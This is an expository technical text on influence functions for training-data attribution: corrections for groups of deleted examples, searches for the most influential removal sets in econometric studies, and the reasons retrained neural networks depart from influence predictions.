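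where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. The product of the first two factors is positive when the labels agree and negative when they differ. Two examples with similar inputs and the same label are therefore partly redundant when one adds them to a training set, while similar inputs with different labels help to locate the boundary between the classes. The same pattern appeared in three image classifiers, where the class pairs with the lowest average interactions contained similar-looking images with different labels.

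This correction has no effect when f is linear in the parameters, because H_f is then zero. It leaves every influence estimate in the five-point table unchanged, even though removing one point changes the effect of removing another. Rescaled influence corrects a different error, the one in the predicted parameter change.

Correcting only the measurement can make a prediction worse. In the five-point regression, removing both points at x = 2 reduces the loss on a test point at (1, 1) by 0.264. The influence estimate of this reduction is 0.144, and adding the interaction term lowers it to 0.125. Heo and colleagues interpret the term as capturing diminishing returns from removing redundant harmful examples, but here the second deletion moves the slope much more than the first. For a test point at (2, 0), the loss rises by 1.85, and the correction improves the estimate only from 0.22 to 0.30.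 Most of the error comes from the estimated parameter change, which the method does not correct.

### Six combinations of dataset and model

Heo and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression on handwritten digits, and with small neural networks on digits, clothing images and two regression datasets. They also tested it with a larger network, ResNet-9, on photographs. For each combination of model and dataset, they made 50 groups by picking a random example and adding the examples with the most similar model outputs. Each group had 400 examples, or 100 for the smallest dataset. They measured the average test loss.

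The corrected estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, up to 0.67 higher than the influence estimate. Also adding Basu and colleagues' term either left the correlation almost unchanged or reduced it substantially. TRAK and TracIn, two other additive attribution methods, performed about as well as the plain influence estimate.

Measuring average test loss probably favored this correction. That loss tends to be near its own minimum at the trained parameters, where its slope is small and its curvature accounts for much of any change. The loss on a single badly misclassified example has a larger slope, so the correction should matter less for it. The results also concern only the order of the groups, so they don't show how accurately the size of each group's effect was predicted.

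### Choosing training data for a language model

Heo and colleagues also used the interaction term to choose examples to add, which reverses the linear term. If S is the set chosen so far and v_S is the sum of its members' vectors, the predicted change in loss from adding candidate i is

−∇fᵀvᵢ + v_SᵀH_f·vᵢ + ½·vᵢᵀH_f·vᵢ

The method repeatedly picks the candidate with the lowest value. The middle term penalizes candidates that resemble those already in S. Since the algorithm stores H_f·v_S and updates it after each choice, it never has to compute all the pairs.

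In the Llama-3.1-8B experiment, the researchers chose a separate 5% of the pool for each of the seven tasks. They computed the scores on a copy of the model briefly trained on a random subset, then fine-tuned the original model on the chosen examples.

| Selection method | Average over seven tasks | Grade-school math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest individual influence estimates | 57.3 | 19.4 |
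| Random | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| With the interaction term | 66.9 | 52.7 |

The corrected method beat random selection on all seven tasks and had the best score on five. On grade-school math, two methods that select examples by the similarity of their text representations to the task's did better, scoring about 58. Selection took about 31 GPU-hours in total, whether by individual influence or with the interaction term, because most of the time goes to computing gradients and the repeated selection adds only about 50 seconds per task.

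This is good evidence that penalizing redundancy helps, but weak evidence that the predicted changes in loss are accurate. Fine-tuning on thousands of new examples is a large change, and the experiment measured task scores without comparing them with the predictions. None of the competing methods explicitly penalized redundancy, so a simpler rule for choosing varied examples might have worked just as well.

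The table below compares the corrections. The computation is what each needs beyond an ordinary influence estimate.

| Method | Missing term restored | Additive? | Extra computation | Tested range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled influence | Each removed example's own curvature | Yes | One product with H⁻¹ per example in generalized linear models | Logistic regression, 0.1–5% removed |
| Doubly rescaled influence | The same, plus a random group's average share of the curvature | For groups of one size | The same, plus one multiplication | Logistic regression, random groups |
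| Second-order group influence | The group's joint curvature, to second order | No | One extra solve per group | Logistic regression, 1.6–60% removed; poor results on neural networks |
| Interaction-aware influence | Curvature of the measurement | No | Products with H_f | Groups of 100 or 400, from logistic regression to ResNet-9; data selection for Llama-3.1-8B |

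## Searching for the set whose removal matters most

An analyst may want to know whether removing any small set of examples would overturn a result. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) defines the most influential set of size k as the one whose removal changes the measurement most in a chosen direction. Trying every set is rarely possible. A sample of 400 observations contains about a billion sets of four, and at one second per refit, checking them all would take more than 33 years.

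Searching with influence estimates is harder than predicting the effect of removing a given set. The search keeps only the set with the largest estimate, so errors on a few unusual sets can change which set it picks, even if the estimates are accurate for nearly all the others. In linear regression, the estimates are furthest below the actual effect for sets that contribute much of the curvature, and these are often the sets whose removal matters most. The search can therefore miss the set with the largest actual effect.

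### Rank, sum and refit

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, propose an additive shortcut for checking whether a small fraction of a sample, such as 1%, determines a study's conclusion. It has four steps:

1. Express the conclusion as a measurement and a threshold. An effect changes sign when it crosses zero, and it loses significance when its confidence interval reaches zero.
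2. Compute each observation's influence estimate for that measurement.
3. Sort the estimates and add them up from the top until the total crosses the threshold or the set reaches the size limit.
4. Remove the chosen observations and refit the model once.

Sorting is enough because the predictions are additive. When the conclusion is about statistical significance, the derivative must also include how the weights affect the standard error.

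The refit shows the actual effect of removing one particular set, and the most influential set of that size must have at least as large an effect. If the refit flips the conclusion, that proves a small set can do so, but otherwise some other set of the same size might still flip it.

### One household in 16,500

One example in the paper is a randomized trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect of access to loans on business profits was −4.55 dollars per two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88. According to the influence estimates, removing one particular household would raise this figure by 4.95. Refitting without that household gave +0.40, as predicted. Removing 15 households gave +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant positive effect.

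The prediction is accurate here because the regression only compares the average profits of two large groups. Each household's leverage is one divided by the size of its group, so removing 15 households barely changes the curvature.

Broderick and colleagues also examined a study of Oregon's 2008 lottery for Medicaid, the public health insurance program. For most of its seven health outcomes, removing around 0.5% of more than 20,000 survey respondents reversed the sign of the effect, although most of the original p-values were well below 0.01. For one outcome, removing 381 people was predicted to produce a significant negative effect, but refitting without them gave a negative effect that was not significant. Other results were much more robust. In a study of cash transfers in Mexico, reversing one of the effects on poor households required removing 697 observations, or 6.6% of the sample.

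Results from large samples can also be this sensitive. Let σ be the standard deviation of the influence estimates after multiplying each by the sample size n. The largest predicted change from removing a fraction α of the data is σ times a number that depends on α and the shape of the estimates' distribution, and can't exceed √(α(1 − α)). For normally distributed estimates and α = 1%, that number is about 0.027. It stays the same as n grows, while the standard error, about σ/√n, shrinks. Above roughly 5,400 observations, the linear approximation therefore predicts that removing 1% of the data can reverse the sign of a barely significant result. This can happen with a correct model and no faulty observations, so a sign reversal doesn't show that the removed data were bad.

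### A guarantee for small fractions

Broderick and colleagues prove an error bound that holds simultaneously for every set containing at most a fraction α of the data. It therefore covers whichever set the search selects. For smooth problems with enough curvature and a small enough α,

prediction error ≤ C₁·α

actual change ≤ C₂·√α

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the problem. As α shrinks, the bound on the error falls faster than the bound on the change. But the second line is only an upper limit, so the relative error can still be large if the actual change is much smaller than √α. Broderick and colleagues do not expect the constants to be useful in practice, and "small enough" may mean less than one observation, in which case the theorem covers no deletions at all. In a simulated regression with 5,000 observations, the approximation was very good for removals below 2.5%.

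They also found a failure in a Bayesian model that combined seven microcredit trials from different countries. One parameter describes how much the effect of microcredit varies between countries. The search chose 177 households, 0.5% of the data, whose removal was predicted to lower the logarithm of this parameter from −2.3 to −4.1. Refitting the model without them raised it to −0.15 instead. The parameter can't be negative, and linear approximations tend to fail near such a boundary. Taking the logarithm removes the boundary, but the approximation still failed.

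### Amplification

Ranking by influence can fail even when only one example is to be removed, because the estimates ignore leverage. Hu and colleagues therefore consider leverage-adjusted greedy selection, which ranks examples by their exact single-deletion effects. In linear regression, this is equivalent to ranking by rescaled influence. The method finds the best set if the curvatures of different examples don't overlap, but otherwise it can fail in two ways.

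The first is amplification, where removing a set has a much larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. Suppose we fit y = θx to six points at (1, 1), one at (1, −3) and two at (3, 0). The fitted slope is 0.12, and we want the pair whose removal raises it most.

| Points removed | Sum of influence estimates | Sum of exact single deletions | True change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
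| (1, −3) | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| one at x = 3 | 0.043 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| (1, −3) and one at x = 3 | 0.168 | 0.198 | 0.280 |
| both at x = 3 | 0.086 | 0.135 | 0.309 |

Both rankings choose (1, −3) and one point at x = 3, but removing both points at x = 3 has a larger effect. Together these two points supply 72% of the curvature, and as in the five-point regression, keeping either one reduces the effect of removing the other. The rankings' choice is only modestly worse here, but the formula for identical copies implies that amplification has no upper limit.

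Hu and colleagues prove that leverage-adjusted selection can fail in this way whenever two clusters of identical copies have different leverage. They choose the test point and the errors in the targets to produce the failure, so the proof doesn't show how often it happens in real data.

### Cancellation

Cancellation occurs when removing a set has a smaller effect than removing only part of it. For example, we fit a line with an intercept to six points: (−2, −1), two at (−1, −1), two at (1, 5), and (2, −7). The fitted line is flat at zero. We measure its prediction at x = 0, which we want to raise by removing points.

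| Points removed | Prediction at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| (2, −7) | 2.33 |
| (−2, −1) | 0.33 |
| one at (−1, −1) | 0.22 |
| (2, −7) and (−2, −1) | 2.00 |
| (2, −7) and one at (−1, −1) | 2.56 |

Leverage-adjusted selection takes the two points with the largest individual effects, (2, −7) and (−2, −1). But removing (2, −7) tilts the line so that its left end drops from above (−2, −1) to below it. The point (−2, −1) then pulls the line up, so removing it as well lowers the prediction. The best point to remove along with (2, −7) is one of those at (−1, −1), which still lie below the line.

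For some measurements, ranking examples by influence is impossible. If the measurement is the total training loss, its gradient at the trained parameters is zero, so every example has a score of zero.

### Refitting after every removal

Adaptive greedy selection removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates the scores, and chooses the next example. Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma proposed it for this problem in 2021, and statisticians had used similar procedures to find outliers since at least 1980.

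In the cancellation example, adaptive selection finds the best pair. After removing (2, −7), it recalculates the scores and chooses a point at (−1, −1). Hu and colleagues prove that it always finds the best pair in their cancellation setting if that pair includes the single most influential example. The amplification example doesn't satisfy this condition. There, adaptive selection removes (1, −3) first and can't put it back, so it never selects the pair at x = 3.

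Hu and colleagues compared adaptive selection with one-pass rankings using a linear regression for the strength of concrete, a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and a small neural network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits. For every set size, the adaptive method found sets with larger average effects and did better on more of the 50 test points. On a synthetic dataset with two opposing clusters of 50 points, however, the two methods performed similarly for sets smaller than a cluster, and adaptive selection did better only for larger sets.

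Repeated refitting can be slow. The neural-network experiment took about 28 hours for sets of up to 50 digits, even though the researchers removed five digits at a time and used warm starts.

Greedy selection also isn't guaranteed in general to find a set close to the best one. It always achieves at least 63% of the best possible value when a problem has diminishing returns, meaning that each addition to a set helps less as the set grows. Hu and colleagues show that the second-order approximation to removal effects generally lacks diminishing returns, and infer that the exact effects probably lack them too. In the amplification example, the second removal at x = 3 has a larger effect than the first.

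Choosing which examples to keep is similarly difficult. Heo and colleagues selected training images from a pool of 5,000. Adding the second-order term of Basu and colleagues gave better results than plain influence estimates, but still worse results than random selection at most subset sizes.

### Failures with and without refitting

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, judge a method differently, by whether it detects that some set of at most 1% of the data can flip a conclusion, even if it doesn't find the most influential set. They distinguish two types of failure. In a failure without refitting, such a set exists but the method predicts that none does. In a failure with refitting, the analyst removes the suggested set and fits the model again, but the conclusion doesn't change.

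A method can choose the right set and still underestimate its effect. In the earlier five-point regression, suppose the conclusion is that the slope is below 0.5, and we may remove two points. Ranking by influence selects both points at x = 2 and predicts a slope of 0.47 without them, which would leave the conclusion intact, but refitting gives a slope of 1. One refit corrects this mistake, but it doesn't help when the method chooses the wrong set. In the nine-point amplification example, suppose the conclusion is that the slope is below 0.41. Removing the pair chosen by influence raises the slope only to 0.40, while removing the best pair raises it to 0.43.

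Huang and colleagues used linear regression to test several methods on synthetic and real data. The table shows whether each method found a flip after refitting. The adaptive version recalculates the exact single-deletion effects after each removal.

| Data | Slope before and after removing the critical points | Ranking by influence | Ranking by exact single effects | Adaptive selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
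| 1,000 points and one extreme outlier | about 1 → about −1 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1,000 points and a distant cluster of ten | 0.52 → −0.99 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 1,000 points with nearly equal x and a separate cluster of ten | 7.40 → −1.04 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Activity of two genes in 65,539 mouse cells; 172 removed | 0.536 → −0.003 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Pool area and price of 340 homes; three removed | 207.8 → −6.7 | fails | fails | succeeds |
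| Body measurements of about 130 sparrows; one removed | −0.69 → 0.40 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

Ranking by influence failed on the same five datasets with and without refitting. The single outlier lies at x = y = 1,000,000 and pulls the line so close to itself that its residual almost disappears. Huang and colleagues prove that the influence estimate of such a point approaches zero as the point moves further away, while the estimates of other points need not. Ranking by exact single deletions solves this problem but fails on clusters because of masking, where each outlier hides the effect of the others. Their theory shows that this can happen with only two distant points, because the sum of their exact individual effects goes to zero as they move away together, even if removing both would change the slope substantially.

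The researchers thinned the housing data so that three homes made up about 1% of the sample. Both rankings also failed without this thinning, when the limit on removals was 0.2% of the data.

Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which adaptive selection with exact effects failed, although they could construct artificial ones. On 75,000 simulated observations with 50 features, adaptive selection took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for ranking by influence. They recommend adaptive selection with exact effects for linear regression, along with plots of the data. The clusters in their simple examples are obvious in a scatter plot, but clusters can be much harder to see with many features.

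Even adaptive selection can't prove that a conclusion is robust. That requires an exact search or a proven lower bound on the number of deletions needed to flip the conclusion. Some algorithms can provide such a bound for linear regression.

### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the search exactly for problems where the removal effect is a ratio of two sums. The main example is a linear regression with one coefficient. Let gᵢ be the gradient of example i at the fitted coefficient and cᵢ = xᵢ² its curvature. Removing a set S changes the coefficient by

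Σ gᵢ / (H − Σ cᵢ)

with both sums running over S. This is the Newton step, which is exact here. The numerator and denominator are each additive, but their ratio is not.

The algorithm starts with a trial value η and asks whether any set of size k has a larger effect. As long as the remaining curvature is positive, a set has an effect above η exactly when

Σ (gᵢ + η·cᵢ) > η·H

The right side is the same for every set, so the best candidate is the set of k examples with the largest scores gᵢ + η·cᵢ. The algorithm calculates that set's actual effect, uses it as the next η, and sorts the examples by their new scores. η starts at zero and increases with each update until no set has a larger effect. There are only finitely many sets, so the search must eventually stop at a global maximum.

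With η = 0, the scores are just the gradients. In a one-coefficient model, these rank examples in the same order as their influence estimates, so the first round is the same as Broderick and colleagues' ranking and refit. Later rounds give higher scores to examples that contribute a lot of curvature.

In the nine-point example, the initial scores are 3.12 for (1, −3) and 1.08 for each point at x = 3. The first round therefore selects (1, −3) and one point at x = 3. Removing this pair changes the slope by 0.28. With η = 0.28, the scores become 3.40 and 3.60, so the second round selects both points at x = 3, and removing them changes the slope by 0.309. The third round selects the same pair, so the search ends.

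Konrad and Kuschnig checked the algorithm against exhaustive search on small simulated datasets, with more than 10,000 runs for each type of data, and it always found the optimum. It took less than 0.2 seconds to choose which 100,000 of a million observations to remove. Across their main speed tests, it needed a median of three rounds and never more than six.

They then traced the most influential sets in the seven microcredit trials as k increased. The best set of size k often did not contain the best set of size k − 1. The same happens in the nine-point example, where the best single deletion is (1, −3) but the best pair excludes it. Adaptive selection never drops an earlier choice, so it can't move from one such set to the next. It usually came close to the maximum effect even when it chose different observations. The exception was the Mongolia trial, where the best set for lowering the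 estimated effect of microcredit changed abruptly at one size, and adaptive selection stayed well below the maximum from that size on.

Konrad and Kuschnig show that, for a fixed k, ranking observations by their individual scores becomes correct to first order as the dataset grows, under conditions that prevent any k observations from contributing a substantial share of the curvature. Interactions among the removed observations matter when they make up a sizable part of the data or include a few points with high leverage.

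The exact result covers one coefficient at a time. If the regression has other inputs or an intercept, the method first subtracts their estimated contributions from x and y, and does not recalculate them after a deletion, so its answer can differ from a full refit. In the six-point cancellation example, x and y both average zero, so subtracting the averages changes nothing. Without (2, −7), the slope through the origin is 1.75, but refitting the intercept too gives 2.33. Cancellation also can't occur in the one-coefficient problem, because if two removals each raise the coefficient, removing both raises it more than removing either alone. An analyst whose model has several parameters should still refit all of them after removing the chosen set.

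## Why retrained neural networks depart from the prediction

Most of the models discussed so far have a single minimum, which training reaches. A neural network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well, and people often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. At that point the loss may be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, so the Hessian may have no inverse, or its inverse may be a poor guide to how far the parameters will move. When researchers remove a single training example and retrain the network, these three problems account for far more of the disagreement with the influence estimate than linear extrapolation does.

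### The case for fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether the close match Koh and Liang found for one small network extends to other networks. They trained a network, picked a test example, and deleted training examples one at a time, continuing training from the existing parameters after each deletion. They then correlated the changes in the test example's loss with the influence estimates.

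"Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile" begins with the Iris data, four measurements on each of 150 flowers, using a network small enough for its Hessian to be inverted exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing examples was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.51. The Hessian was then singular and required damping, and the estimated parameter changes were much further from the real ones. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. An approximate solver did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, so the solver was not the main problem.

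The table shows their rank correlations for larger networks, ordered from smallest to largest within each family. For each network, they used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on it.

| Network | Digits, with weight decay | Digits, without | Photographs, with weight decay | Photographs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
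| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The first row is the 2,600-parameter network from Koh and Liang's paper, so their earlier result held up but did not extend to deeper networks. Even for that network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image, and it dropped when Basu and colleagues deleted images with low estimated influence rather than high. Weight decay usually raised the correlation, but it lowered it for two of the networks trained on photographs.

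On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15. As a control, Basu and colleagues continued training for the same two extra epochs (passes through the data) without deleting anything. The loss on one test image fell by 0.68, and the loss on the other rose by 0.07. They point out that such changes can outweigh the effect of deleting one photograph, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the accuracy of the influence estimates.

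Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width. They retrained only the last layer, which makes the test easier. On larger datasets, they too found that the correlation dropped sharply as networks grew. But the test loss made sudden jumps during retraining on digits, which suggests that the parameters had left their original minimum. They concluded that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent fragility.

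### A chain of six models

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) worked out how much each possible cause contributes. They built a chain of models from full retraining to the influence estimate, changing one thing at each step.

| Model | Starting parameters | What training minimizes | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
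| Cold start | original initialization | loss without the deleted example | – |
| Warm start | trained parameters | the same | warm-start gap |
| Proximal | trained parameters | the same, plus a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters | proximity gap |
| Proximal Bregman | trained parameters | changes in the current predictions, plus the same penalty, minus the loss on the deleted example | non-convergence gap |
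| Linearized | trained parameters | a quadratic approximation of the row above | linearization error |
| Influence estimate | trained parameters | the same quadratic, solved approximately | solver error |

In the experiment, 20 random training examples were deleted one at a time, and all six models were computed for each deletion. The cold-start runs lasted one and a half times as long as the original training and used the same batch order for the original length. The intermediate models were trained from the existing parameters for half the original length. Each gap was measured as the distance between the two models' outputs, averaged over the training set.

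Bae and colleagues call the first three differences "gaps" because each comes from comparing the exact answers to two different questions. Only the last two are errors of approximation.

### Many minima

A warm-start gap can occur even in a linear model with two parameters. Suppose the training set has two examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1. Training from θ = (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), which fits both examples perfectly. If we delete the second example, every model with θ₁ = 1 fits the first perfectly.

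Retraining from (0, 0) never moves θ₂, so it ends at (1, 0), and the prediction for the deleted input falls from 1 to 0. Continuing from (1, 1) changes nothing, because the remaining loss is already zero. The influence estimate is also zero, because the deleted example has no residual. It therefore exactly matches the warm start from (1, 1) but misses the entire drop in the prediction after the cold start from (0, 0).

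A network with more parameters than examples typically has many minima, so the result of retraining depends on the initialization and the optimizer's path. For a quadratic loss, for example, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to its starting point. The influence estimate uses only the slope and curvature at the trained parameters, which contain no information about the initialization.

### Damping changes the target

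Damping adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal. Adding the penalty ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖² to the loss, where θˢ are the trained parameters, changes the influence estimate in the same way. A damped estimate is therefore the first-order prediction for retraining with a penalty for moving away from θˢ. Weight decay is different because it pulls the parameters towards zero, and does so during the original training as well as during retraining.

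In the five-point regression, deleting one of the points at x = 2 changes the slope by 0.156, and the undamped estimate is 0.099, which is 36% too low. Damping of 11 doubles the curvature and halves the estimate to 0.050. Retraining with the corresponding penalty would change the slope by 0.061, so the damped estimate is only 18% below this penalized change, but it is 68% below the effect of ordinary deletion. More damping makes the linear approximation more accurate, but the change it approximates is less relevant to ordinary deletion.

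Damping of strength λ multiplies the estimated parameter change by s/(s + λ) in a direction where the loss has curvature s. It hardly affects the estimate in strongly curved directions and nearly eliminates it in flat ones. Damping can therefore change the ranking of training examples as well as the size of their estimated effects.

Damping can also confuse comparisons between solvers. Koh and Liang reported that the stochastic solver LiSSA gave more accurate results than conjugate gradients, the standard alternative. Bae and colleagues traced the difference to the software, which used a different damping strength for each solver.

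### Training that stopped early

If training stops before reaching a minimum, continuing it changes the model even when no examples are deleted. Suppose that training on the earlier values 2, 4, 4 and 10, whose mean is 5, stopped at θ = 4. Continuing without the 10 moves θ to 3.33, while continuing with all four values moves it to 5. Deleting the 10 therefore makes a difference of −1.67. Comparing the retrained model with the stopped one gives only −0.67, because that comparison also includes the increase of 1 from the extra training.

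Bae and colleagues deal with this by replacing the training loss with one for which the current parameters are already optimal. The resulting target is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. In words, it is the model obtained by raising the loss on the deleted example while keeping the predictions on all the training data, and the parameters themselves, close to what they were. With summed losses and k for the deleted example,

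PBRF = the θ that minimizes D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ) − ℓₖ(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, which measures how much the output for example i has changed. It is the loss at the new output minus the value there of the tangent to the loss at the old output. For squared error, this is half the squared change in the output. For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, minimizing the Dᵢ is equivalent to training with each label replaced by the model's current prediction. If the loss is convex in the output, every Dᵢ is at least zero, and all are zero at θˢ. Without the −ℓₖ term, θˢ would therefore be a minimum wherever training had stopped.

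In the example with four values and no damping, the PBRF minimizes 2(θ − 4)² − ½(θ − 10)². The minimum is at θ = 2, a change of −2. The influence estimate at θ = 4 is −6/4 = −1.5, a quarter too small, as it was at the true mean. The difference that deletion makes after full training is −1.67, and the estimate happens to be closer to this than to the PBRF change it is meant to approximate. The errors won't always cancel in this way.

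The PBRF also explains the common practice of replacing the Hessian of a network's loss with the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The full Hessian combines the curvature of the loss as the outputs change with the curvature of the outputs as the parameters change. The Gauss–Newton Hessian keeps only the first part. It has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, so any positive damping makes it invertible. For the PBRF, the second part vanishes at θˢ because the slope of each Dᵢ with respect to the output is zero there. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the damped Gauss–Newton formula therefore gives the exact derivative of the PBRF, though extrapolating from that derivative to a full deletion is still an approximation.

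### How large each gap was

The table gives the average distances between outputs for some of the models that Bae and colleagues tested. The units differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model and task | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
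| Small network, strength of concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

For the networks, the difference between retraining and the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) was much larger than the error in approximating the PBRF. But these distances exaggerate the contrast. The non-convergence gap includes all the movement caused by longer training, most of which has nothing to do with the deleted example. Deleting one example also barely moves the PBRF, so the linearization error could hardly be large when measured this way.

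Correlations are better evidence because they depend on differences between deletions. For logistic regression, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with leave-one-out retraining. For a small network with two hidden layers, that correlation was 0.03, but the same network's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Across five networks trained on digits, correlations ranged from −0.28 to 0.51 with warm-start retraining and from 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF were sometimes lower, such as 0.52 for LeNet.

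In an appendix experiment more relevant to predicting deletions, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference. This removes most of the effect of longer training without using the PBRF. On four datasets, the correlation with influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary warm starts. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from comparing a model that had trained for longer with one that hadn't.

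The reply to the fragility paper convincingly explains what the formula computes, but the formula is still not a good predictor of retraining from scratch. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* points out that learning an example and then being pushed to do badly on it is not the same as never having seen it. The PBRF is therefore the wrong target for predicting what a model would have been like without a certain document, however accurately one can approximate it.

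The difference matters less for some uses, such as finding mislabeled examples. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the images in a set of handwritten digits, then ranked all the images by each one's estimated influence on its own loss. The top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabeled images. Later work has largely accepted the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses it to interpret influence estimates for language models, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a way to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of the original derivation.

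### One deletion and many

Bae and colleagues found that linear extrapolation was a minor source of error for single deletions. When they removed larger shares of the digits from a small network's training set, the linearization error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew. For a large group, then, errors from the missing curvature and the interactions described in earlier sections add to the mismatch between the PBRF and retraining. A high correlation with the PBRF for single examples therefore doesn't show that the sum of a thousand estimates is reliable.

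Wider networks had smaller linearization errors, since their outputs are closer to linear in the parameters. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced the overall discrepancy, in agreement with Basu and colleagues. Depth had no clear effect, contrary to their findings.

### Predictions that fade

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) argue that the lack of convexity is less of an obstacle than it seems. They assume that the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and that the Hessian is invertible, though it may have negative curvature. They prove that after a small change in the training examples' weights, there is another point with zero gradient nearby, and the influence function gives the direction to it. But retraining is not guaranteed to end at that point.

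Negative curvature causes numerical trouble. In one ResNet, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the weight decay was only about 0.0001. To make every direction curve upwards, the damping would have to exceed 5, which would more than halve the estimate in every direction with a positive curvature below 5. The choice of solver also mattered much more than it did for Bae and colleagues, who used the Gauss–Newton Hessian. The conjugate gradient method, which assumes positive curvature, produced estimates with no predictive power. A related method without that assumption fixed the problem.

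The obstacle they consider most serious is that two training runs drift apart. Suppose one run uses the original loss and the other uses a loss changed by a small amount ε. Let S be the sum of the learning rates (step sizes) so far. Schioppa and colleagues prove that

distance between parameters ≤ C·ε·S·(1 + e^(2AS))

where C limits how much the change in the loss alters the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. The exponential appears because a small difference in the parameters changes the next gradient, which adds to the difference, and so on. A first-order prediction requires the distance to stay roughly proportional to ε, with a constant that does not blow up.

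An upper bound doesn't show that the runs actually diverge this fast, so the researchers measured the distance for BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and for a ResNet trained on photographs. In both cases the distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

They then tested the predictions directly. Starting from a partly trained model, they subtracted a hundredth of one training example's loss from the loss of every batch and continued training. They did this for 32 training examples and measured the change in loss on 16 test examples at each step, keeping the batch order and all random choices fixed. For BERT, the correlation between the measured changes and the influence scores was high after a few steps, then quickly fell and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high, and it also declined. The correlation also faded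 for T5 and a vision transformer.

Because the random choices were fixed, ordinary variation between runs can't explain the decline. But the disturbance was larger than a deletion. Each pass through the data has several hundred batches, so subtracting a hundredth of the example's loss at every batch removes more than the example contributes. The effect of a true deletion might remain predictable for longer. The small networks in the two-run comparison by Bae and colleagues still had correlations of 0.52 or more after 500 further epochs, so the rate at which predictions worsen varies between models.

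Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence functions can predict the effects of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, but not retraining in general. The proximity penalty implies something similar, since stopping early has a similar effect to penalizing distance from the starting point. To correct a mistaken prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, relabeled them, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. For BERT, this worked far better than relabeling random examples with the same label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2% on average.

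### Finding the data behind a grammatical rule

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on language models by removing all the sentences with a given grammatical property instead of a single example. For each property, they trained one GPT-2-type model on the full text and another on the text without those sentences. They took the test questions that only the first model answered correctly and checked whether the training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property.

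Each grammatical question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model should give the correct one a higher probability. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and their influence on the incorrect one. For facts, such as the capital of Poland, the model had to choose the right answer from a list under three phrasings. The researchers removed the training sentences that mention both parts of the fact. For less common names, they also removed sentences that mention only one part.

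The table shows results for the largest models, trained on about 5 billion tokens. The last column gives the highest share of the top ten sentences that have the property, across three ways of approximating the Hessian.

| Property | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without them | Share in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("there are few cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
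| Words like "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
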